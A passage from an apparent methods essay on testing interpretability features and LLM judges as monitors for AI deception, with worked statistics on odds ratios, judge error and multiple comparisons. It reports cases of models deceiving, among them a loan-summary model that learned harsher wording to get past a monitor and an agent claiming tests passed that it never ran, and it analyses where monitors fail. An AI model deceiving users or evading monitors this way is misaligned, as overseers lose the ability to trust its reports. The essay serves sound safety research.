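5. A random sample of ordinary traffic, which determines how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use.

Epidemiologists have long used several control groups for the same reason. Cole, in a text published by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes a study of whether removing the tonsils causes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The researchers were unsure whether to control for patients' social class in childhood or in adulthood, so they used siblings and spouses as two separate control groups. The relative risk was 1.4 with siblings and 3.1 with spouses. Averaging the two would have concealed the disagreement, which Cole considers potentially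 very informative.

The same concern applies to a detector's training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained lie detectors on one dataset and used them on another, and the mismatch could raise the false positive rate to impractical levels.

### Matched pairs from one prompt

The strictest control for an output is another output from the same prompt. Human studies cannot match cases to controls this closely, because even identical twins have lived different lives. However, the analysis must account for the pairing.

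Suppose a team finds 100 prompts on which a model sometimes misbehaves, and takes one case and one control from each. It records whether the feature fires in each output.

| | Fires in control | Does not fire in control | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fires in case | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Does not fire in case | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Ignoring the pairs, the feature fires in 50 of 100 cases and 30 of 100 controls, so the odds ratio is $(50 \times 70)/(50 \times 30) \approx 2.33$. The matched odds ratio uses only the pairs in which the two outputs differ:

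$$\text{OR}_{\text{matched}} = \frac{\text{pairs with firing only in the case}}{\text{pairs with firing only in the control}} = \frac{30}{10} = 3.$$

If the feature fires on a given prompt with probability $p_1$ in a case and $p_0$ in a control, then in a matched pair it fires only in the case with probability $p_1(1-p_0)$ and only in the control with probability $p_0(1-p_1)$. The matched calculation works because the first probability divided by the second is the odds ratio for that prompt. If the odds ratio is the same for every prompt, the total counts of the two kinds of pair also have that ratio, even if the feature fires far more often on some prompts than on others. The unmatched calculation pools the prompts, which pulls the result towards 1.

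The standard error of the log matched odds ratio is $\sqrt{1/30 + 1/10} \approx 0.365$, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.5 to 6.1. If the feature were unrelated to misbehaviour, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 studies.

Reports need to print all four pair counts, because the totals of 50 and 30 don't determine the matched odds ratio. The ratio would be 2.33 if the feature fired in both outputs of 15 pairs, and infinite if it fired in both outputs of 30. Doll and Hill chose their controls one by one to match the cases but published only group totals, so nobody can calculate a matched odds ratio from their tables.

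The totals still matter for monitoring because an alarm is applied to each output separately, not to pairs. Its TPR here is 50% and its FPR is 30%. Both rates apply only to prompts that sometimes produce misbehaviour and sometimes don't, because other prompts supply no pairs.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used this design at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They collected 35 pairs from a model they had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They wanted to rank latents for further tests, and a small number of pairs may be enough for that. Estimating an odds ratio takes more pairs, since with 35 in the proportions of the invented table, the interval would run from about 0.9 to 10.

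### When is the feature read?

Doll and Hill could rule out the possibility that lung cancer had made people smoke, because smoking had always begun before the symptoms. Feature studies need a similar check on timing, since a feature can be measured on the prompt, early in the response or after the misbehaviour has begun.

When a case and its control come from the same prompt, they have the same feature readings on that prompt. In the usual kind of language model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two runs of one prompt have the same activations until their responses diverge. No pair would have different readings, so the matched odds ratio would be 0/0. Testing whether a prompt reading predicts misbehaviour requires comparing different prompts, ideally by running each one many times and checking whether higher readings go with higher rates of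 misbehaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing did obtain differences within pairs from prompt tokens, but they measured attribution, not activation. Attribution multiplies a latent's activity on the prompt, relative to its average, by an estimate of how much that latent affects the probability of the response that followed. Because this estimate requires the finished response, attribution can help explain a response afterwards, but a monitor can't compute it in advance.

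Readings taken after the misbehaviour has begun detect it rather than forecast it. A probe averaged over a whole response includes the lie itself, so it may be responding to the lie's wording. Luikham's probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.981 when trained and tested on response tokens, but only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt. Part of this drop may be unavoidable, because sampling leaves some of the outcome to chance. If every prompt had a 50% chance of producing a lie, no reading of the prompt could achieve an AUROC above 0.5. Forecasting is possible in some settings. Raghav's leak probe reached 0.98 before the model had written any of the call it was about to make.

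Recognising misbehaviour once it has begun is still useful to a company that can hold back a message before the user sees it, but less useful after an agent has deleted files. Researchers who claim that a feature forecasts misbehaviour should mark the first token of the misbehaviour in each case and use only the tokens before it. They should also truncate the control texts at comparable positions. Otherwise, the feature has more chances to activate in the longer texts, and the result partly reflects length.

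### Reviewing only what the feature flags

In human case-control studies, finding out about patients' pasts takes effort, but hospitals diagnose the disease as part of routine care. With a model, software can easily record a feature's activation on millions of transcripts, and labelling the transcripts for misbehaviour takes most of the effort. Teams are therefore tempted to label only the transcripts that the feature flags.

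This causes verification bias. In the earlier stream of 100,000 transcripts with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the invented feature flags 5,055 transcripts, including 60 of the 100 cases. Reviewers who read every flagged transcript learn that the PPV is 1.2% but learn nothing about the TPR, because they would find the same 60 cases whether the feature had missed none or 4,000. If they count only the cases they have confirmed, the TPR is 60/60, or 100%, however many cases the feature missed. Likewise, if a team discovered its five incidents by following up a feature's alarms, the feature necessarily fired in all five.

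The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged transcripts as well and weight each result by its sampling probability. If $y_i$ is 1 when labelled transcript $i$ is a case and 0 otherwise, and the team selected it for labelling with probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{estimated number of cases} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

The team reads all the flagged transcripts, so each of the 60 cases it finds in them counts once. If it also reads 5,000 of the 94,945 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and finds two cases, each represents about 19 cases among the unflagged transcripts. This gives an estimate of 38 missed cases and a TPR of 60/98, or 61%. The true TPR is 60%, but the estimate of missed cases depends on only the two that were found, so the 95% interval for the TPR runs from about 30% to 93%.

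A team can often get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling suspicious transcripts more heavily. Suppose a second monitor, which reads the text, picks out 1,945 of the unflagged transcripts, and these contain 30 of the 40 missed cases. The team reads all 1,945 and a random 3,055 of the other 93,000, giving each case found in the random sample a weight of about 30. The standard error of the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 27 to 17. The team still needs the random sample, because without it they would never see a case that both monitors had missed.

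## How certain is it that the cases are cases?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every transcript labelled as a case really shows the misbehaviour. With deception, this assumption can fail because researchers lack a definition that settles whether a transcript is deceptive, or because a judge makes mistakes in applying a clear one.

### When is a false statement deceptive?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and wants. They count a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict its behaviour, and a single transcript rarely shows that it does.

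It is hard, for example, to distinguish a strategy from a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have developed a habit of harsher wording. The summaries alone can't show which, so researchers would have to vary the situation and see how the behaviour changes.

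Role-play causes a different problem. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that they were, and described its own rigid posture and steady gaze. MASK would label this response dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably writing fiction. When they asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

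A model can also give a false answer without hiding that it is false. In an early version of a test from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. Labelling every wrong answer as deceptive would count these open refusals as cases.

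Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to get it to drop the claim. When the prompt instead told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen, it returned to its usual identity once told that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, the claim was an honest mistake, and a study that labelled it a lie would train its detector on honest statements.

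Controls can be mislabelled too. MASK checks a response against one chosen fact, such as whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building. In one transcript, the model admitted that the staff knew but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and who was dealing with them. MASK labelled the response honest, while a judge that read the whole transcript called it deceptive. Smith and colleagues found many disagreements of this kind and often sided with the judge.

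### Can researchers use an easier label?

Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds and find all of them useful but insufficient. One is to take labels from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A written plan to deceive leaves little doubt, but this method labels a model as honest if it deceives without writing down a plan. A test based on such labels can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans.

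Another workaround is fine-tuning. Training a model to lie may only produce a reflex. Training it on invented documents can implant a chosen belief that it might later deny, but the belief sometimes doesn't take hold, so researchers have to check. Studying agents in realistic tasks provides better evidence because an agent's actions can contradict its words, but these tasks also allow more innocent explanations. Detectors trained on simple lies may also catch strategic ones, but demonstrating this requires examples of strategic lies, which researchers lack.

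The remaining workaround is to label knowingly false statements instead of deceptive intent, and the best reply to the whole argument is based on it. *Telling FIBS* counts a transcript as a case if the model's final response asserts something the model believes is false, so nobody has to establish why the model said it. Sometimes the transcript alone is enough to label a case, as when an agent reports that its tests passed although it never ran them. *Telling FIBS* claims to avoid "many, but not all" of the problems Smith and colleagues describe.

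Some evidence suggests that a model's belief can be measured separately from its statement. In *Confidently Deceptive*, three models gave false answers on request, and their average belief that these answers were true was only 5% to 12%. However, a model committed to a lie might also lie about its beliefs. The weaker label also excludes true statements chosen to mislead, and it doesn't settle whether a fictional character's lines are false statements by the model.

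The reply works well where the record contradicts what the model said. A feature tested on such cases can support a claim about knowingly false statements, but not one about strategic deception. The claim about false statements is enough for many kinds of monitoring.

Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one has the lie detector. If the detector works, that model should win more than half the games. The games would have to vary, since a detector might otherwise learn which role a model has instead of whether it is lying.

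### Different lies, different scores

Pooling several kinds of lie under one label can hide large differences in how well a probe detects them. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four parts of Liars' Bench. The table shows scores for their logistic-regression probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths in the network. Its training data included 1,000 examples from a separate collection of lies, which in this comparison were outright fabrications. The last column gives the score of a probe trained on one half of each test set and tested on the other, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

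| What counts as a lie | AUROC at 20% depth | AUROC at 66% depth | Trained on the same kind of lie (20% / 66%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claiming a false identity, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

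Changing the type of lie in the training data also changed the results. At the shallower depth, training on exaggerations worked best for false identities, fabrications for wrong answers, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. For the gender test, leaving out the lies from the separate collection worked best. A mixture of all three types was never best. These rankings are weak evidence, because the results tables don't give the numbers of cases and controls, and Moustafa and colleagues did not test most of the differences for significance.

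The score of 0.14 is less likely to be a fluke because the original Liars' Bench study found 0.12 with a different model. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to simple fabrications. Another possible explanation is that some of the labelled "lies" are trained refusals. Smith and colleagues point out that safety training leads models to deny abilities they have, and that nobody knows whether the models are aware of it. The 0.94 in the last column shows that the model represents the two labelled groups differently, but a probe could achieve that score by detecting refusals.

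### How much depends on the judge?

Even with a detailed definition, different judges may select different cases. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Microsoft. Grok-4.3 simulated a user in 120 conversations of up to six turns with GPT-5.5. Another instance of GPT-5.5 then judged each conversation against ten criteria, such as inventing evidence or agreeing with a claim without justification. The definition is based on how the model's statements compare with the facts supplied for the scenario, regardless of intent.

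The judge found no violation in 82% of the conversations, so about 18% were cases. When the researchers generated the conversations again from the same scenarios, the share without a violation ranged from 82% to 87%. Judging the original conversations again gave 81% to 83%. Changing the method had larger effects:

| Change from the original set-up | Share without a violation |
|---|---:|
| None | 82% |
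| Opus 4.7 as judge | 80% |
| Grok-4.3 as judge | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 as simulated user | over 90% |
| Judge flags any plausible evidence | about 80% |
| Judge flags only unambiguous evidence | over 90% |

Switching the judge from GPT-5.5 to Grok-4.3 would cut the number of cases in the same conversations from about 22 to 6.

Similar totals can also conceal disagreement about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 flagged about 22 and Opus 4.7 about 24, but they agreed on only 10 of the 36 that at least one of them flagged. They gave the same label to 94 of the 120 conversations, or 78%, mostly because both passed the easy ones. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected if the judges flagged the same numbers at random:

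$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} \approx \frac{0.783-0.690}{1-0.690} \approx 0.30.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If a team tested a feature on the cases GPT-5.5 flagged, more than half would be cases that Opus 4.7 did not flag. The team could keep only the 10 that both judges flagged, but these are probably the most blatant cases, so the feature's TPR on them may be too high.

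The choice of judge can also determine which model appears more honest. Of 120 conversations with Opus 4.7, the GPT-5.5 judge flagged 43 and the Opus 4.7 judge flagged 4. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend naming the judge and testing reasonable alternatives.

### When most of the cases are false

When misbehaviour is rare, most of a judge's flags can be false, just like most of a feature's alarms. Suppose misbehaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 transcripts, and a judge flags every real case but also 1% of controls (a specificity of 99%). Among 100,000 transcripts, it flags all 100 real cases and 999 of the 99,900 controls, so only about 9% of the transcripts it flags are real cases.

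We now test the invented feature, which fires in 60% of real cases and 5% of controls, assuming that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the feature.

| | Flagged by the judge | Feature also fires |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real cases | 100 | 60 |
| Controls flagged by mistake | 999 | 50 |
| Case set | 1,099 | 110 |

The measured TPR is 10% instead of 60%, and the odds ratio falls from 28.5 to 2.1. A useful feature looks nearly worthless.

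The judge's mistakes can also inflate the odds ratio if the feature responds to whatever misleads the judge. Suppose a feature fires in half of the transcripts that the judge flags by mistake and in 5% of everything else, including the real cases. Its odds ratio with the judge's labels would be about 16, even though it is useless for finding misbehaviour.

At a base rate of 25%, 97% of the cases flagged by the same judge would be genuine. Fogliato and colleagues point out that false positives also add up across a judge's criteria, as they do across the turns of a transcript. A judge with ten independent criteria, each with a 1% false positive rate, would flag almost 10% of honest transcripts.

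*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that uncorrected rates from an imperfect judge are generally biased, and recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on transcripts that people have also labelled. A team can then correct the base rate with the formula given earlier for alarms, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The small human-labelled sample again limits how precise this correction can be. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of 200 human-labelled controls, the interval for its false positive rate is 0.1% to 3.6%. The judge flags 1.1% of the stream in the example, so the corrected base rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 1%, which is about ten times the true figure. Running the judge on more transcripts doesn't remove this uncertainty, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical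 Accuracy* (2026) points out. The judge's error rates may also change when it is used on another model's outputs, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that they can be reused only if they stay stable.

The correction also adjusts only the rate and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. To remove the false cases, people need to read the flagged transcripts, which is feasible with 1,099 of them, but this won't find the missed cases.

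### Do missed cases matter?

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that missed cases leave odds ratios nearly unbiased. They examined 21,708 responses from nine models that accept images, looking for descriptions that favoured the Chinese government's official narrative. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200. The main judge, Opus 4.7, missed 23 of the 41 cases that a majority of the experts identified, a sensitivity of 44%, and had 3 false positives by the same standard.

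The argument is easy to apply to a feature. Let $\pi_1$ be the true share of cases among transcripts where the feature fires, and $\pi_0$ the share where it doesn't. If the judge has sensitivity $s$ in both groups and never flags a control, the observed odds ratio is

$$\text{OR}_{\text{observed}} = \frac{s\pi_1/(1-s\pi_1)}{s\pi_0/(1-s\pi_0)} = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{1-s\pi_0}{1-s\pi_1}.$$

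When both shares are small, the last fraction is close to 1. The true odds ratio is then also close to $\pi_1/\pi_0$, so the missed cases hardly matter. For example, if a judge misses half of the invented feature's 100 cases at random, the feature fires in about 30 of the 50 that remain. That is still 60%, and the odds ratio stays near 28.5.

This conclusion holds only if misbehaviour is rare in both groups. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the judge flagged 36.5% of responses when the prompt named a subject without showing an image, and 8.8% in the standard image test. Those shares give an odds ratio of about 6. If the judge detected 44% of cases in both conditions and had no false positives, the true shares would be 83% and 20%, and the odds ratio would be roughly 20.

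False positives must also be much rarer than real cases, even where the feature doesn't fire. Yang and colleagues put the false positive rate at no more than 1.5%, or 3 of 200 responses. But only 159 of those responses were controls, so the rate is 1.9%, with an interval from 0.4% to 5.4%. The judge flagged only 1.6% of responses from non-Chinese models to English prompts, so false positives could account for all of them. Misbehaviour also has to be rare, but the rarer it is, the larger the share of flagged cases that are false. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would lower the invented feature's odds ratio from 28.5 to about 23.

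The judge must also be equally sensitive whether or not the feature fires. If the judge catches 90% of cases where the feature fires and 45% of cases where it doesn't, it finds 54 of the 60 and 18 of the 40, and the odds ratio doubles to 57. This could easily happen if the feature responds to blatant lies, since those would also be easier for a judge to spot.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that equal sensitivity can't be assumed. If each judge misses the same share of cases from Chinese and non-Chinese models and has no false positives, all judges should find the same ratio between the two groups, even if some judges miss more cases than others. Opus 4.7 found that the Chinese models favoured the official narrative 3.2 times as often as the non-Chinese models, while GPT-5.5 and the human experts both found a ratio of 1.6.

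### What to report about the labels

Labellers should not see the feature's activation. A reviewer who knows that a "deception" feature fired may label a doubtful transcript as a case. If this happens with 10 of the 50 controls in which the invented feature fires, the table will show firings in 70 cases and 40 controls, and the odds ratio will rise from 28.5 to 41.6. If the team used the feature to help select transcripts for review, it should mix them with unflagged ones and shuffle the order. The same precautions apply to a judge's prompt. The team should also explain any partial blinding. For example, Yang and colleagues' experts labelled every response themselves, but their software highlighted the ones on which the two judges disagreed.

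A reader needs the following information to assess the labels:

1. The definition, including how it treats role-play, omissions and honest mistakes, and how anyone could verify a label. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) grades collections of human lies in this way. In 22 of its 41 datasets, the experiment determined who lied, but nobody can check the individual statements.
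2. The judge's name and version, its full prompt, and how much evidence it needs before it flags a transcript.
3. The size of the human-checked sample and how the team chose it. The sample must include transcripts that the judge passed, or it can't reveal missed cases.
4. The counts behind any agreement figure. Yang and colleagues' experts agreed 99% of the time on whether a response was in the right language, but their kappa was below 0.2 because nearly every response was. On the official narrative, they agreed only 65% of the time, so the standard for checking the judge was itself uncertain.
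5. The judge's error rates for cases and controls separately, and for transcripts with and without a firing if there are enough of them.
6. The number of transcripts excluded for lack of a clear verdict, and how often the feature fired in them. Dropping the doubtful ones can make the feature look better than it is.
7. Whether the people and models that assigned the labels had access to the feature's activation, or to anything derived from it.

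## What corrections does a search over thousands of features need?

Suppose a team tests each of the 32,768 latents in Enkhbayar's SAE for an association with misbehaviour and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the latent had nothing to do with misbehaviour. Even if that were true of every latent, about $0.05 \times 32{,}768 \approx 1{,}638$ would pass. The team could then read through 1,638 names and would probably find a few that sound like deception. (The number is lower for sparse latents, because one that fires in only two of 20 transcripts can't reach 0.05 even if both are cases.)

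Geneticists face the same problem on a larger scale. Hua, Nichols and Ghosh (2014), in *Multiple Comparison Procedures for Neuroimaging Genomewide Association Studies*, worked with brain scans and 448,244 genetic variants from 741 people. Each scan has 31,622 points, which makes about 14 billion pairs of point and variant. An earlier study tested variants point by point and found no association that survived correction. Its researchers later looked at only two brain measures from previous literature and found two variants. Hua and colleagues merged the points into 119 regions and tested all the regions together, so each variant needed only one test.

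### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

A team can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery. For $m$ independent tests of irrelevant features at level $\alpha$, it is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. At the 5% level this is 23% for five tests, and a false discovery is practically certain for 32,768 tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps the rate at or below $\alpha$ by counting a feature as a discovery only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. This works even if the features are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

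The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false. If a search makes $R$ discoveries, of which $V$ are false, then

$$\text{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\,\middle|\,R>0\right]P(R>0).$$

Benjamini and Hochberg introduced this measure in 1995, along with a procedure for controlling it. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $i$ at which the p-value is at most $i\alpha/m$, and accepts every feature up to that rank. Here are both corrections applied to five features at the 5% level.

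| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Four features pass without correction, two pass Bonferroni and three pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, whether a feature passes also depends on the other features' p-values. If the last p-value were 0.045 instead of 0.20, it would pass at rank five and all five features would count as discoveries, including the one at 0.041.

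*Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025), a study of Reddit users, uses Bonferroni for a few questions fixed in advance and Benjamini–Hochberg for a broad exploratory search. For SAE latents, it likewise makes sense to use Benjamini–Hochberg when a team wants a shortlist for further tests and can tolerate some false entries, and Bonferroni when it announces a single deception feature, since a false positive would then make the whole claim wrong.

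Benjamini–Hochberg is risky when a team picks a few features from a long list, because its 5% limit on the expected share of false positives applies only to the list as a whole. Suppose 1,000 latents pass, mostly because transcripts with lies contain more error messages. The p-value threshold at rank 1,000 is 0.0015, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's. On average, up to about 50 of the 1,000 could be false positives, and the three latents with the most sinister names could all be among them.

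Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, proposes a compromise for economists who compare groups of texts on about 10,000 SAE latents at once. The researcher chooses a number $k$, and the procedure limits the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries. With $k=1$, this probability is the family-wise error rate.

### How many cases does a search need?

With ten cases and ten controls, even a latent that scores higher in every case than in any control fails a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents. Only one of the 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the 20 transcripts are the cases gives this result, so the one-sided exact p-value is about 5.4 in a million. The Bonferroni limit is about 1.5 in a million. Such a latent can still pass Benjamini–Hochberg if enough other latents also have small p-values. Four latents that separate the groups perfectly would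 be enough, because the limit at rank four is about 6.1 in a million.

With 11 cases and 11 controls, perfect separation has a p-value of 1.4 in a million and passes Bonferroni correction. Weaker associations need more data to pass. In an earlier example, a feature fired in 6 of 10 cases and 5 of 100 controls, which gives a p-value of about 4 in 100,000. That was convincing because the team had named the feature in advance, but a search of 32,768 irrelevant latents should produce about one result that strong.

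As the number of tests grows, the number of transcripts needed rises steeply at first and then slowly. For a roughly normal statistic, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a given difference needs about five times as many transcripts to search 32,768 latents as to test one. Running 120 times as many tests as that would require only about 35% more transcripts.

Searching also weakens the claim that a feature fired in all five incidents. If irrelevant latents each fire in a fifth of transcripts, about ten of the 32,768 will fire in all five by chance.

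A team can reduce the number of tests by dropping some latents before testing, as long as it doesn't use the labels to choose them. If it keeps only the 512 most active latents, the Bonferroni limit rises to about 1 in 10,000, and perfect separation of ten cases from ten controls passes easily. But a latent specific to rare misbehaviour may rarely activate, in which case the team would never test it.

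### Correlated latents and permutation tests

Many SAE latents overlap. A hundred might respond to apologies in slightly different contexts, and if the sampled cases happened to contain more apologies than the controls, all hundred could appear to predict misbehaviour. They would amount to one finding, so a report should group latents that tend to fire on the same transcripts.

Bonferroni may be much stricter than necessary when latents are correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. Carlson cites a version by Benjamini and Yekutieli that controls it under any form of dependence. This version divides every limit by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$, which is about 11 for $m = 32{,}768$ latents.

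A permutation test uses the correlations actually present in the data:

1. Calculate the chosen statistic, such as the AUROC, for every latent.
2. Shuffle the case and control labels, recalculate the statistic for every latent and record the largest value.
3. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times.
4. For a latent whose real value is $T$, count the shuffles in which the largest value was at least $T$. Its corrected p-value is $(1 + \text{count})/(B+1)$.

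If a hundred latents always fire together, they affect the largest value no more than one latent would, so the other 99 don't make the significance threshold stricter.

The shuffle has to account for prompts, because outputs from the same prompt aren't independent. If each prompt produces only cases or only controls, the team must shuffle the labels of whole prompts. With five prompts that produced lies and five that didn't, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so no p-value can be below about 0.4%, even with 1,000 transcripts per prompt. About 130 of 32,768 irrelevant latents would separate the ten prompts perfectly by chance. If each prompt supplies one case and one control, the team swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. Twenty pairs allow about a million arrangements, so a latent that was higher in the case than in the control in every pair would pass even a Bonferroni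 correction.

The shuffled analysis must also repeat every step that used the labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) gives a good example, in which a classifier uses a language model's activations to sort evidence into four categories. Each permutation randomly remaps the four labels, using the same mapping for all items in a scenario. In tests that also used the labels to choose the classifier's settings, the researchers chose them again for each permutation.

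*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* compares the effects of steering its deception features with those of steering random groups of the same number of features. This can show that arbitrary features have less effect, but it doesn't account for the search, because the researchers used a selection procedure only for the deception features. A fairer comparison would apply the same procedure to shuffled data.

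### Enkhbayar's knockoffs

Enkhbayar's November 2025 paper is a rare attempt to control the FDR among SAE latents. It uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents. The copies should have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but contain no information about the labels beyond what the originals provide.

The researcher fits one model to the real latents and the knockoffs together, and scores each latent by how much larger its coefficient is than its knockoff's:

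$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

An irrelevant latent has no advantage over its copy, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents have scores of $t$ or more. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

where $q$ is the target FDR, and selects every latent with a score of at least $t$.

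Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using a logistic regression that predicts whether each sentence is positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar first cut the 32,768 latents to the 512 with the highest average activation. With a target FDR of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored $-0.158$ or lower.

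Prescreening by activity is legitimate because it ignores the labels. But the evidence for the method's reliability is thin. Sentiment is common and easy to label, and the balance of positive and negative reviews gives the regression far more information than 40 cases of deception would. Enkhbayar also generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, although SAE latents are often exactly zero. The FDR guarantee requires knockoffs that match the latents' real distribution. Enkhbayar acknowledges the use of a normal distribution in the abstract, but claims in the introduction that the guarantee needs no assumption of normality.

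Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined latents encode sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because a latent can fail to pass for lack of evidence. The regression also measures what each latent adds to all the others, so two latents that carry the same signal may each add little and both miss the threshold. Irrelevant latents should have negative scores about half the time, so a negative score doesn't show that a feature is "misleading", as the paper suggests it does.

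Some of the paper's other numbers are weaker evidence than they look. It reports a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.4, which is the mean score of the selected latents divided by the mean absolute score of the rest. The latents were selected by these same scores, so a high ratio is unsurprising. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training data. Knockoffs are generated randomly, and the paper uses a single seed, so readers can't tell how much the list of 129 latents would change with another draw. The paper also says researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false discoveries, but the FDR is an average over repeated studies, so any one list may contain more than that.

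The method also needs many relevant features. With a target of 10%, the 1 in the numerator forces it to select either no latents or at least ten. If only three latents tracked deception, it would either miss them or return them with at least seven others.

### When a random network passes the test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. On 300 film reviews from IMDb, several components of the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, with p-values below 0.05.

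A multiple-comparison correction should remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation, and correction can't remove a real association. Reviews containing "awful" and reviews containing "wonderful" are different inputs, and some of that difference survives a pass through random layers, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

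The paper recommends testing against randomised networks rather than against chance. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the network with new random weights and count how many do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is again $(1+\text{count})/(B+1)$. With 1,000 IMDb sentences and 100 random copies, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. On a second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a third experiment, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from the word embeddings of Pythia-160m, the vectors that enter the first layer, but the later layers of the trained model still did significantly better than randomised ones.

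A random network can't lie, so a team would have to test a deception feature by feeding it transcripts from the trained model. The team would also need to correct for the search. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 1%, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents would take more than 650,000 networks. If the team instead compares the best latent in the trained network with the best latent in each random one, 20 random networks are enough for the 5% level. Each would need its own SAE, which takes a lot of compute, but the paper also suggests tests that need less, such as randomising a single block of layers.

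How much this test matters depends on the claim. If a company says its model has an internal representation of deception, a feature that works equally well in a random network does not support the claim. The same feature could still be useful in a monitor, although a text-only classifier might then work just as well.

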